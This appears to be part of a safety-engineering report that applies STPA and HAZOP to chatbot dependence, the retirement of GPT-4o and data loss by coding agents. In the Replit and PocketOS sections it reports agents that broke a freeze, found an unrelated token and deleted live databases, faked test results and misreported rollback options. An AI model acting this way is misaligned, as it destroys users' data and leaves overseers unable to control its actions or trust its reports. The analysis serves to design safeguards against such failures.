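Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the second removal, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship and 29% mentioned users' rights. Only 2% of posts with interpretable content were mainly about alternatives. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, to sort the posts.

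These studies show that some people were distressed, but they cannot show how many. Only people with strong feelings use such a hashtag, and Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts. People also write differently for an audience. Depending on GPT-4o for work is not H2, and neither is a strong attachment unless it displaces people or care. Neither Lai nor Wu measured anyone's health or relationships, so there is no proof that the withdrawals caused a loss in the sense used here.

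### Unsafe control actions over weeks

The earlier list of hazards does not cover the withdrawal of a model. Removing GPT-4o cannot cause H2, because it ends the reliance. The analysis needs a fourth hazard, H4, in which a user who relies on the service loses it and has nothing to replace it.

A team could have written H4 in the spring of 2025. Lai cites research on Replika, a companion app whose users reacted as if their companions had died when its maker removed erotic role-play in 2023. But H4 was added to this reconstruction only after the GPT-4o protests, so hindsight is the more likely reason it is included.

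| | Controller | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U7 | Model | Not given | The model does not encourage the user to turn to people or care when the user is giving them up for the chatbot | H2 |
| U8 | Model | Stopped too soon | The model drops the subject after a reminder or two when the user is still withdrawing from people | H2 |
| U9 | Interface | Applied too long | The interface keeps inviting the user back when weeks of use have been displacing people or care | H2 |
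| U10 | Operator | Given | The operator keeps a feature that raises use when the rise comes from people who are withdrawing from others | H2 |
| U11 | Operator | Given | The operator withdraws a model when some users rely on it and have nothing to take its place | H4 |
| U12 | Operator | Applied too long | The operator goes on offering a model when users are becoming dependent on it and a safer one is available | H2 |

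U11 and U12 conflict. OpenAI reports in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 did better than its predecessor at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. If so, keeping GPT-4o exposed more people to H2, and removing it exposed already attached users to H4. As with the fire on the moving train, the solution is to change something else. The operator could close the old model to new users at once and give existing users a long handover. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025 by restoring GPT-4o only for paying customers, though in response to protest.

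### Why nobody notices the dependence

In the scenario behind U7 and U8, the model has no record of the preceding weeks, so it can't tell whether a user who writes at midnight about a bad day at work has only had a bad day or stopped calling anyone else weeks ago. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance, which is the risk that depends most on what happens between conversations.

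The replies can also work against their own purpose. In one of OpenAI's published examples of a good reply, a user prefers talking to AI, and ChatGPT responds that it is there to add to what people give the user, not replace them. It then ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier, which invites another message. JCOTS lists follow-up questions among the design features that prolong conversations and may foster dependence. A therapist might well ask the same question, but a chatbot conversation, unlike a therapy session, has no set end.

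U9 would matter less if users could easily stop when they wanted to. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) covers posts from two Reddit forums, one about chatbot addiction and one about the dangers of AI. About 15% of the classified posts were mainly about addiction, dependence or the displacement of relationships, and another 13% were about relapse, recovery and support. People who join a forum on chatbot addiction are not typical users, but the posts are a reason to doubt that the user can be relied on as the controller who ends the session.

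### When dependence registers as success

U10 follows from treating return visits as a sign of success. Suppose a million people use a service three days a week on average, and a new feature turns 1% of them from three-day users into daily users. Weekly visits rise by 40,000, or 1.3%. They would rise by the same amount if 4% of users found the feature handy and came back on one extra day.

An operator that looks only at the total cannot tell the first case, where 10,000 people may be in trouble, from the second, where nobody is, and will keep the feature in both. This can happen even if no one at the company wants dependent customers. Finding out who made the additional visits and what those people had stopped doing would take deliberate effort.

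The same measure can also make a withdrawal look harmless. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second removal, it justified the decision partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. For every 100 million daily users, that is 100,000 people. They had stayed with the old model for six months after its replacement became the default, so they probably included many of those most attached to it. A small share is a good reason to expect that few people will be affected, but it doesn't indicate how severely.

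### Constraints, and what companies and states required

Inverting U10 gives the rule that the operator must not keep a feature that makes people dependent. Like the rule against sycophantic updates, this rule achieves nothing if the operator has only the same misleading measurement to go by. A usable version would require the operator to measure reliance separately from use, among the heaviest users, for at least four weeks before and after a major change. The questionnaires and classifiers needed to do this existed by March 2025. With about ten weeks between major updates, a four-week test would have been slow but possible.

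Breaks are easier to require, but the evidence for them is weaker. If dependence causes the long hours, rather than the reverse, interrupting the user does not address the dependence. In the trial, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after three hours of continuous use would hardly ever have appeared, although dependence rose with daily time well below three hours. A reminder aimed at H2 would have to track use over days and weeks.

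The constraint on withdrawals is that the operator must not remove a model until it has given notice, offered a replacement that users have had time to try, and checked how the most attached users are coping. The withdrawal plan could also say who may keep access for longer. OpenAI made such an exception in 2026, but for organisations. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks after ordinary users lost it.

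State legislatures took up some of the same problems. By the end of July 2026, legislators in 34 US states had introduced about 100 chatbot bills, and 16 states had enacted chatbot laws. Several states modelled their proposals on a 2025 California law. JCOTS has summarised the provisions that most of the proposals share, and these can be compared with the constraints derived here.

| Constraint | What OpenAI has done | What the state laws typically require |
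|---|---|---|
| Measure reliance among heavy users over several weeks | Published one estimate of prevalence; tests replies for emotional reliance before release | Reports on safety and incidents, with no common duty to measure reliance |
| Interrupt use that is displacing people or care | Reminders to take a break in long sessions | Extra protection for minors; in California, a reminder every three hours |
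| Keep encouraging outside contact | Trains its models to do so | Referral to crisis services for suicide and self-harm |
| Retire models with notice and a handover | None in August 2025; two weeks' notice and adjustable warmth in newer models in 2026 | Nothing in the shared provisions |

The laws deal mainly with emergencies and with children, whereas H2 develops slowly and affects adults too. Many also exempt long lists of products, and JCOTS notes that these exemptions may cover mainstream chatbots. That would leave out most of the people concerned. In a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by JCOTS, only 5% of those who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.

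Virginia's SB 796 came much closer to an STPA constraint. It would have required operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk to them. The legislature sent it to JCOTS for study instead of passing it. JCOTS's recommendations leave out the duty to identify such users. JCOTS instead recommends that companies file an assessment of emotional and relational risks, and that chatbots remind all users, including adults, to take a break every two hours.

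There are reasonable arguments against a duty to detect dependence. The operator would have to monitor the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people to find a small fraction of them, and would wrongly label some contented users as unwell, which some of them would resent. In September 2025 ChatGPT began switching to a different model in the middle of emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu found that about 8% of the posts with interpretable content were mainly about such interventions, often with complaints that the chatbot had become more rigid. For an attached user, a switch like this is a small version of U11 at a moment of distress. An operator could avoid many of these problems by using its classifiers only to produce totals for large groups of users. It would then learn which features to change, but not which users need help.

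### Level of match

The slow growth of dependence and the withdrawal of GPT-4o again need separate scores.

| Level | Dependence | Withdrawal of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard | Yes (H2) | Only once H4 is added |
| 2. Unsafe control action in context | Yes (U7 to U10) | Yes (U11) |
| 3. Causal scenario | Yes: return visits count as success, and no record spans the weeks | Mostly: the operator counts the remaining users but not what they would lose |
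| 4. Requirement that would have blocked it | Not shown | In part |

The scores in the middle column depend less on STPA than they appear to. OpenAI had already warned about emotional reliance in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, so a team did not need STPA to name the hazard. STPA adds the link between the hazard and the company's measure of success. An analyst finds that link by asking the routine question about misleading feedback, as with the April update.

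Level 4 is out of reach for dependence because nobody has published evidence that any safeguard reduces it. OpenAI estimates that an update in the autumn of 2025 cut replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80%. On a deliberately difficult test, the updated GPT-5 met those standards in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the previous version. These are large improvements in the replies, but a user could receive an excellent reply every night for a year and still have stopped seeing friends. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes newer tests that simulate extended conversations, which is closer to the problem, but simulated users have no social lives to measure. To find out whether the safeguards work, OpenAI would have to follow real users for months and ask about their lives outside the chatbot.

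The requirement would have prevented the model from being withdrawn without warning in August 2025, but probably not the distress that followed. The second removal came with notice and a warmer replacement, and people protested more. By then, though, they had an organised movement, and the handover lasted only two weeks. A much longer handover might have gone better, but no company seems to have tried one with a model that people were this attached to.

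## Data loss by coding agents analysed with STPA

Hazard H3, in which data changes irreversibly without an authorised decision, is much easier to recognise than a delusion or an unhealthy attachment, because the records are either present or missing and the commands that removed them usually leave a trace. Two incidents have detailed first-hand accounts, one from July 2025 and one from April 2026.

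### The code freeze on Replit

Replit is a service that builds software from requests in plain language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr's account, he had told the agent to freeze all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

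heise's *Artificial intelligence* reconstructs the sequence from Lemkin's screenshots. A standing rule in the project required the agent to get permission for every change and to show him the change first. At some point the agent reported that the database appeared empty, and it ran `npm run db:push`. In projects of this kind, that command normally alters a database's tables to match the definitions in the code. Replit then used one database for preview, testing and production, so the command reached the live data. It remains unclear why a full database looked empty. The query may have been faulty, or an earlier step may already have removed the records.

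The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The machine-written summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* mentions "permanent data loss", which Lemkin's posts contradict. He described the project as a demo app and said his real loss was about 100 hours of work.

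### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what followed. The agent encountered a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Within nine seconds the production database was gone, along with the backups Railway kept in the same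 volume.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data. His newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning his customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were, and he spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By Monday it had restored the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

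Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published the reply as a confession. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This may be true, but a language model asked to explain an action produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the actual cause, so the request that the agent sent to Railway is better evidence than the confession. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below* thought that asking the question at all showed a misunderstanding.

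Both databases were restored, so neither incident strictly meets H3, which requires an irreversible change. But PocketOS still spent a weekend without its bookings. The analysis below uses a better wording of H3, in which live data changes or disappears without an authorised decision and its owner cannot promptly restore it. This correction relies on hindsight, though an engineer used to planning for outages would probably have included recovery time from the start.

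Similar incidents have continued. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups had recovered only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes an agent's deletion of 48,000 files in September to mishandled junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes how an agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a Swedish reality show in October. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such damage, and its count does not show how often agents cause it.

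### The control structure around an agent

The earlier diagram for chatbots needs more detail at the bottom for coding agents. Below the agent is the tool layer, the software that runs the agent's commands (Replit's platform or the Cursor editor), and below that is the host that stores the data. The live data and its backups are the processes that all three control.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
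|---|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the task, declares a freeze, approves commands, orders a restore | Mostly the agent's messages | What the agent can reach, and whether the data is intact |
| Agent | Shell commands, requests to other services | The output of commands, the text of the conversation | Which database a command will affect, and how |
| Tool layer | Runs, holds or refuses the agent's commands | Results and error codes | Which commands need approval |
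| Host | Changes or deletes data, makes and removes backups | The request and the credential that comes with it | What this credential entitles the caller to do |

The user is at the top of this structure and sees the data mainly through the agent. A dashboard may offer a direct view, but the appeal of coding agents is that the user doesn't have to check it. The host, at the other end, receives a request and a valid credential. It cannot determine whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request, or what the user had asked for.

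The diagram also shows that several companies share control. In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic trained the model, Cursor ran the commands, Railway held the data and PocketOS chose the token. A safety review inside any one of these companies could have found its own part acceptable. Railway's interface was safe enough if everyone who sent a delete request intended the deletion, and a coding agent was fairly safe if it could not reach a powerful credential.

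### Unsafe control actions for H3

| | Controller | Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| U13 | Agent | Given | The agent runs a command that deletes or overwrites data when the data is live and nobody entitled has approved that change |
| U14 | Agent | Stopped too soon | The agent abandons a restructuring of the database when it has removed the old tables and not finished the new ones |
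| U15 | Tool layer | Too early | The tool layer runs a destructive command before the user has answered the request for approval |
| U16 | Host | Given | The host erases the backups of a volume when it is erasing the volume itself and the owner has no other recent copy |
| U17 | User | Not given | The user does not order a restore when the data is missing and a usable backup exists |

U13 covers both deletions, and U16 covers Railway's part in the second. U14 and U15 match neither incident, but they are not false alarms, because database engineers would accept both as real.

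U17 is the least obvious entry and probably the one an engineer would leave out without STPA, because it does not attribute the deletion to anyone. It came close to happening on Replit, where Lemkin had been told that he had nothing to restore.

### How the agent comes to delete live data

Working U13 through the four classes of scenario gives a different cause each time, and most of them occurred.

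The agent may choose the wrong command even when it has the information it needs. Lemkin's freeze and the standing rule were both in the text the agent was working from. An ordinary program containing the line "if frozen, refuse" would refuse every time. In a language model, the same rule is text that makes some actions less likely, and the rest of the conversation can outweigh it, including what looks like an emergency. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the PocketOS agent also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked.

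In the second class, the feedback is wrong or missing. Replit's agent got an empty result and treated it as a fault to repair. At PocketOS, the agent worked with the volume's identifier, and nothing in the exchange with Railway showed that the volume held production data. An engineer could require every response from the host to state which environment it comes from. That would help, but a person or an agent can overlook a label, so it can't be the only safeguard.

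The third class concerns a correct command that is lost before it takes effect. Lemkin's order to freeze reached the agent but went no further, because neither the tool layer nor the database had a corresponding setting. Only the agent could carry out the order, which was meant to restrain the agent itself.

Finally, the controlled process may respond to a harmless command in an unexpected way. On Replit, a change to what looked like a development database altered the live one, because they were the same database. Lemkin had never imagined this was possible. Similarly, a deletion can follow a Windows junction out of the intended folder. Better judgement by the agent would help little in these cases, because the commands would be reasonable if the system worked as most people expect.

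### Stated and enforced constraints

To find out whether a freeze declared in a chat is an enforced constraint or only an instruction, an analyst can ask whether a forbidden command would still run if the agent issued it. On 20 July, two days after he announced the deletion, Lemkin tried again to freeze the code and saw the agent break the freeze within seconds. "There is no way to enforce a code freeze in vibe coding apps", he wrote, referring to apps that let users build software by describing it to an AI.

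Crane reached the same conclusion about the standing instructions that Cursor gives its model, which he calls "advisory, not enforcing". He wants the systems that receive the commands to enforce the rules. For a hazard analyst, this is the most useful point in his post, because it moves the constraint from the agent, which might be wrong, to a controller that does not depend on the agent's judgement.

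Restrictions enforced in the tool layer can also fail. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane recounts that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced this restriction, after an agent had deleted files and stopped processes although the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A restriction in the tool layer is therefore better than an instruction, but the host should also have its own.

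Watching the agent is a poor substitute for either. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the 48,000 files were allegedly deleted in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Even a user who noticed at once would have been too late to prevent most of the loss.

### When the agent reports on its own accident

After the deletion, Lemkin got most of his information about the damage from the agent that had caused it. He had already found that it covered up bugs with made-up data and false test reports. He still believed its statement about the rollback at first, and told Fortune (2025) that next time he would challenge such a claim.

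Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack, gave the correct answer, which is that a rollback reverts database changes as well as code. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on backups, so it answered without the information it needed. The constraint is the same whether or not the answer was a lie, as Lemkin called it. The user must be able to learn the state of the data and the backups without going through the agent.

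PocketOS shows that a dashboard can fail in the same way. Abdelwahab explains for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the old interface the agent called also deleted the records of the backups, so they looked unavailable on screen. Railway separately keeps off-site copies in case of a disaster at a data centre. Crane restored his three-month-old backup believing that nothing newer might exist. His information came from the host rather than an agent, but it was still wrong for a whole weekend.

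### The constraints and the fixes

These scenarios lead to four constraints, which the table compares with the changes Replit and Railway made. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

| Constraint | Replit | Railway | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach no credential that could change live data | The agent edits only the development database and reads live data from a read-only copy | Narrower tokens already existed; the company will reconsider how users choose one | Other databases that a user connects; broad tokens already saved on disk |
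| A person confirms each destructive change to live data outside the chat | The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval | A 48-hour delay on deletion through the API, in place of confirmation | People who approve without reading |
| Backups survive anything the agent can do | Rollback of code and data; seven days to recover a removed database | Deleted backups also last 48 hours | Losses that nobody notices in time |
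| The user can check data and backups without the agent | One-click restore | Backups no longer vanish from the dashboard at once | Users who ask the agent first |

Replit's first fix, separating the databases, is the strongest in the table because it works even if the agent ignores the user, misreads a query and has no information about a freeze. The company's chief executive announced the change within days of the incident, and according to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database.

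But some routes to live data remained. Publishing an app still applies changes in the development database's structure to production, and if the user doesn't confirm that a column has been renamed, Replit drops the data in it. Apps copied from another app under an older system shared a database with the original until Replit shut such databases down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident. Replit also announced a chat-only mode for planning. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, since it restricts only one way of using the agent.

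Before the incident, Railway's 48-hour delay applied to deletions made in the dashboard but not to those made through the API, so the same action could be undone only from the dashboard. STPA would routinely compare these routes because they are two control paths to one process. A similar safeguard failed in Google's quota tool, where nobody received notice that a cut was pending. Abdelwahab describes an undo function but mentions no alert to the owner. Crane noticed the deletion at once, so the delay would have let him reverse it, but a company that lost a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon would have only until Sunday afternoon to find out.

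Requiring a user to type DELETE into a box can stop a tired person from deleting data by mistake, but it doesn't stop an agent that can fill in the box. Crane therefore asks for confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message or email, though even email fails if the agent can read the user's inbox. The request should also come from the host and state what will be deleted, such as "production database, 1,206 records", because someone asked to approve `npm run db:push` can't tell from the command what data they would lose.

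Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's hosted server, which offers them a fixed set of tools, and concludes that an agent there can't go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other route to Railway, but the PocketOS agent had others and found the token for one of them.

### STPA applied to tool use

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose deriving such constraints before an agent is deployed. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books a clinic appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to a colleague.

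As in the first step of STPA, the developers turn the values of everyone affected into losses, so that privacy becomes the leak of private information. They then ask which behaviours could cause these losses and write requirements to prevent them. They go beyond STPA by turning each requirement into a rule precise enough for a program to check. For example, "Emails must not reveal private details" becomes a rule that no data private to the recipient may flow into the email tool, and "Tell people about changes" becomes a rule that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

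A separate program would intercept each tool call and apply the rules in four tiers. It would block some sequences, require others, let safe ones through without asking, and send ambiguous or high-stakes ones to the user. The fourth tier is deliberately narrow because people who get too many approval requests stop reading them. The rules only work if each tool and piece of data has a label, such as "private" or "can write to the outside world". Doshi and colleagues want these labels to be mandatory in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

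They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Its analysis tool searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. Useful sequences, such as moving an event and notifying the attendees, were still possible under the rules.

The proof covers a small formal model and involved no language model. Doshi and colleagues leave for future work both the program that would intercept real tool calls and any measurement of how often it would annoy users. They draw no control structure and list no unsafe control actions, so they tested little of what distinguishes STPA from other ways of writing requirements. They mention the deletion of important events as a risk but don't analyse it. Coding agents are close to general-purpose, whereas Doshi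 and colleagues restrict the approach to agents with one narrow job, on the grounds that precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose agent.

Still, the four tiers fit H3 well. A developer could block the agent from deleting production data, require a fresh backup before any change to a table, allow deletions in a disposable copy, and have the agent ask the user about the rest. The difficulty is that the tiers depend on labelled tools, and PocketOS's agent sent its request with `curl`, a general command for contacting web services, rather than a tool named "delete volume" that someone could have labelled. An interceptor would have seen only a shell command, so it would have had to work out what the request would do at Railway or block the agent from contacting Railway at all. This is another reason to put the last check at the host, where the request's effect is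 clear.

### Does this add anything to ordinary access control?

Many engineers reacted to these incidents by asking who had given the agent so much access. One wrote in a FreeBSD forum thread, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that at least the backups should have been out of the agent's reach. The objection is largely right. Separate environments, narrow permissions and backups stored elsewhere are long-established advice, and a good database administrator could have written the first three constraints quickly without drawing a diagram.

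Replit and Railway already knew the remedy without a hazard analysis. Replit announced that it was introducing separate development and production databases in a post called *The Safest Place for Vibe Coding*. Plushcap, which indexes company blogs, dates the post to 15 May 2025, two months before Lemkin lost his data. Crane writes that Railway's users had been asking for narrower tokens for years. An STPA might have given Replit a reason to finish separating the databases before promoting the product for live apps, but this is speculation, and plenty of companies have ignored hazard analyses.

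Access control leaves part of the problem untouched because it controls only whether a request may run. No permission rule would have corrected the false report about the rollback, or the dashboard on which the backups appeared to be gone. A list of permissions has no equivalent of U17, which on Replit determined whether the data was lost for a day or permanently.

People also have to understand the permissions they grant. Crane complains that all of Railway's tokens gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that Crane's had the widest scope available, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice clear. If he is right, Crane could have used a narrower token but didn't know it. An analyst documenting each controller's process model therefore has to ask what the person creating a token believes it can do.

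The change from people to agents also matters. A participant in the Hacker News thread who runs such a service argued that an interface that deletes everything might have been acceptable before, because users seldom called it by accident and those who did mostly understood the consequences, whereas agents are resourceful at finding a way to start again from nothing. Railway's permission rules rested on an assumption about who was calling, and nobody revisited it when the callers changed. An ordinary access review could catch this if someone thought to repeat it. STPA gives a more definite prompt to repeat the analysis, because a new controller changes the diagram.

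### Level of match

| Level | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard | Yes (H3, reworded to include recovery time) | Yes (H3, reworded) |
| 2. Unsafe control action in context | Yes (U13) | Yes (U13 and U16) |
| 3. Causal scenario | Yes: one database serves testing and production, and only the agent can carry out the freeze | Mostly: the agent takes production for staging, and one request removes data and backups |
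| 4. Requirement that would have blocked it | Yes: the agent has no credential for the live database | Yes: a token limited to domains, or a delay on deletion by every route |

The third row is marked "mostly" for PocketOS because of the token. A team would readily ask what happens if the agent uses a powerful credential. They might not have imagined the agent searching unrelated files for one, although tokens saved on disk are a familiar security concern.

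The level 4 score is better supported here than for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Unlike Google's quota rule, the required safeguards do not rely on the agent having a correct process model. For example, a database that rejects the agent's credential does so whatever the agent has concluded about the situation. Hindsight also influences these scores less, because Replit had announced its remedy before the incident and Railway was already using the delay on its dashboard.

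STPA also suits data loss because a deletion is a discrete command, like opening a train door, and analysts can list the contexts that make it unsafe: the data is live, no one has approved the change, or no separate copy exists. A program can check all three without understanding the conversation. For H1 and H2, the corresponding contexts are that a user is losing touch with reality or giving up their friends, and no component of the service can reliably observe either.

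The best match is therefore in the class of incidents where competent engineers least needed STPA. But the people using these products are often not engineers. Lemkin had built a working app without having to learn which database it used, which was what Replit was selling. A developer that serves such users has to do the hazard analysis for them, whether or not it uses STPA.

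## The same incidents analysed with HAZOP

A HAZOP team begins with the intent of each part of a design, rather than with losses and a control diagram as in STPA. For ICI's engineers, the parts were pipes and tanks. To apply HAZOP to a chatbot, an analyst first has to decide what corresponds to the pipe and the flow.

### From pipes to messages

Chemical engineers had a milder version of this problem. Crawley points out that ICI devised HAZOP for the steady running of large continuous plants. Each step of a batch process, where operators add ingredients in sequence, needs its own analysis with its own guide words. Teams in the 1980s often treated batch plants as if they were continuous and missed some of what could go wrong. A conversation is more like a batch process than a continuous one, because each message changes the starting point for the next.

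HAZOP also needs guide words for the order of events. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts a list of guide words from the international standard. Besides the seven applied earlier to the train doors, the list has four about time. EARLY and LATE describe when an event happens by the clock, and BEFORE and AFTER describe when it happens relative to other events.

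Guiochet replaced the plant drawing with diagrams in UML, a standard notation among software engineers. His nodes are the tasks a robot performs with a person, the messages the two exchange, and the robot's operating modes. One robot he analysed is a motorised walking frame that helps frail patients stand up. For each task, the analyst writes down the conditions that must hold before, during and after it, then applies the guide words to those conditions. Standing up requires the robot to be in front of the patient. Applying NO to this condition gives the case where the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of place, and may fall. Nine conditions and six guide words gave 54 possible deviations for that task.

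In three projects, a single analyst considered between 993 and 2,520 deviations of tasks and messages, and each study took less than half a month. Between 3% and 23% of the deviations led to a recommendation. The rest took little time, so a long list of combinations is less of a problem in HAZOP than it might seem. For the walking frame, the analysis identified every hazard that an earlier workshop with robotics experts had listed, plus others such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff in an emergency. This is modest evidence, because Guiochet's laboratory invented the method and trained the analysts, and there was no accident to predict.

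His readings of the guide words transfer well to chatbots. For a condition, OTHER THAN means that the system treats it as true when it is false. Role-play with a chatbot requires that the user know throughout that it is a story. Applying OTHER THAN to this condition gives "the service assumes the user knows it is a story when they no longer do", which is the main scenario behind U1 in the STPA of delusions. A team that had written the condition down could have derived this scenario from a table published in 2016.

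Guiochet also finds STPA's representation of users as "controllers" unclear. His message diagrams show a person and a robot as two parties who address each other, so an analyst using them for a chatbot wouldn't have to decide whether the user belongs above or below the model in a control hierarchy. But the diagrams leave out the surroundings, such as, in his example, whether a task is done in good or poor light. For a chatbot, they would leave out whether the user is sleeping, taking their medication or spending time with anyone.

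Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extended HAZOP to machine learning. Their case is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. They divide the analysis into three levels. The nodes at the top level are parts of the whole system, such as the link from the camera. At the middle level they are stages of development, such as collecting and labelling data, and at the bottom level they are groups of layers inside the neural network. Qi and colleagues redefined MORE and LESS to mean amounts of data, and added five guide words:

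- WRONG, for an incorrect value or setting
- INVALID, for data that may conflict with another component
- INCOMPLETE, for missing values
- PERTURBED, for data that an attacker has altered
- INCAPABLE, for data that nobody can label

The middle level is the useful one for chatbots. In the vehicle study, applying WRONG to "labelling" identifies a model that recognises things poorly because people mislabelled its examples, and the suggested safeguard is to check the labels. A thumbs-up from a ChatGPT user is also a label, and a user who rewards flattery supplies a bad one. A team that had copied this row in early 2025 would have been examining the cause of the flattery in the April update. The safeguard is harder to apply to chatbots, because a person can check whether a picture shows a dock, but nobody has a reference list of which replies were good for people.

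Qi and colleagues admit that choosing guide words is quite subjective, and that their way of linking the three levels works only when the team happens to use the same words at each level. They advise starting at the top level, because they assume problems are easier to fix there, and going deeper only if hazards remain.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, May 2025) lists HAZOP among more than 100 risk-management strategies that builders of language models could borrow from other fields. It describes HAZOP as a way to prompt analysts to think of what could go wrong, but does not work through an example.

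### Four nodes in a chatbot service

The worksheet below divides the service into four nodes. The intent for the reply node is based on the version of OpenAI's behaviour guidelines in force before the April update. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful, and the guidelines already had a section against sycophancy. The other three intents are assumptions.

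| Node | Design intent | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a message | Answer helpfully and warmly, agree only as far as the evidence allows, and suggest human help when the user needs it | Agreement, confidence, warmth, referral |
| Memory | Carry forward what the user would want kept, within a conversation and between conversations | Confidence, duration |
| Prompt to return | Bring the user back for something useful to them | Warmth, duration |
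| Tool call | Make the change the user asked for, in the place they meant, and report what happened | Scope of action, confidence |

The four nodes and their ten attributes make 14 items to question, and applying 11 guide words to each gives 154 combinations. The table shows twelve of them, with the safeguard the team would ask for in the last column.

| | Node and attribute | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
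|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Reply: agreement | MORE: the reply agrees further than the evidence warrants | Training rewards replies that users like | A false belief hardens | Release tests for agreement that do not use user ratings |
| D2 | Reply: agreement | REVERSE: the reply endorses a claim that the model disputed earlier | The user repeats the claim, and the model's older agreement outweighs its objection | The user takes the change as proof | A second copy of the model, without the chat, checks the claim |
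| D3 | Reply: whole | PART OF: the reply gives only the true facts that suit the user's opinion | The model picks facts to fit the last message | Even a careful user grows surer of a falsehood | Testers ask from both sides and compare the facts |
| D4 | Reply: warmth | AS WELL AS: the reply is warm and also professes love | Role-play runs on after the user has stopped pretending | The user treats the chatbot as a partner and withdraws from people | A rule that the model never claims love as its own |
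| D5 | Reply: referral | LATE: the reply suggests human help after the user has acted | The model waits for a mention of suicide or a diagnosis | The user stops medication without talking to anyone | Referral as soon as the user proposes a drastic step |
| D6 | Reply: whole | NO: the model the user relies on no longer answers | The operator retires it | An attached user loses their main support | Notice and a long handover |
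| D7 | Memory: confidence | MORE: a memory records the user's belief as established | The app stores statements without their source | The next conversation starts from the delusion | The app stores it as the user's claim |
| D8 | Memory: whole | PART OF: the model sees only part of a long conversation | The service drops older messages | The model no longer sees that the user called it a story, or mentioned an illness | The service keeps such statements and tells the user about the cut |
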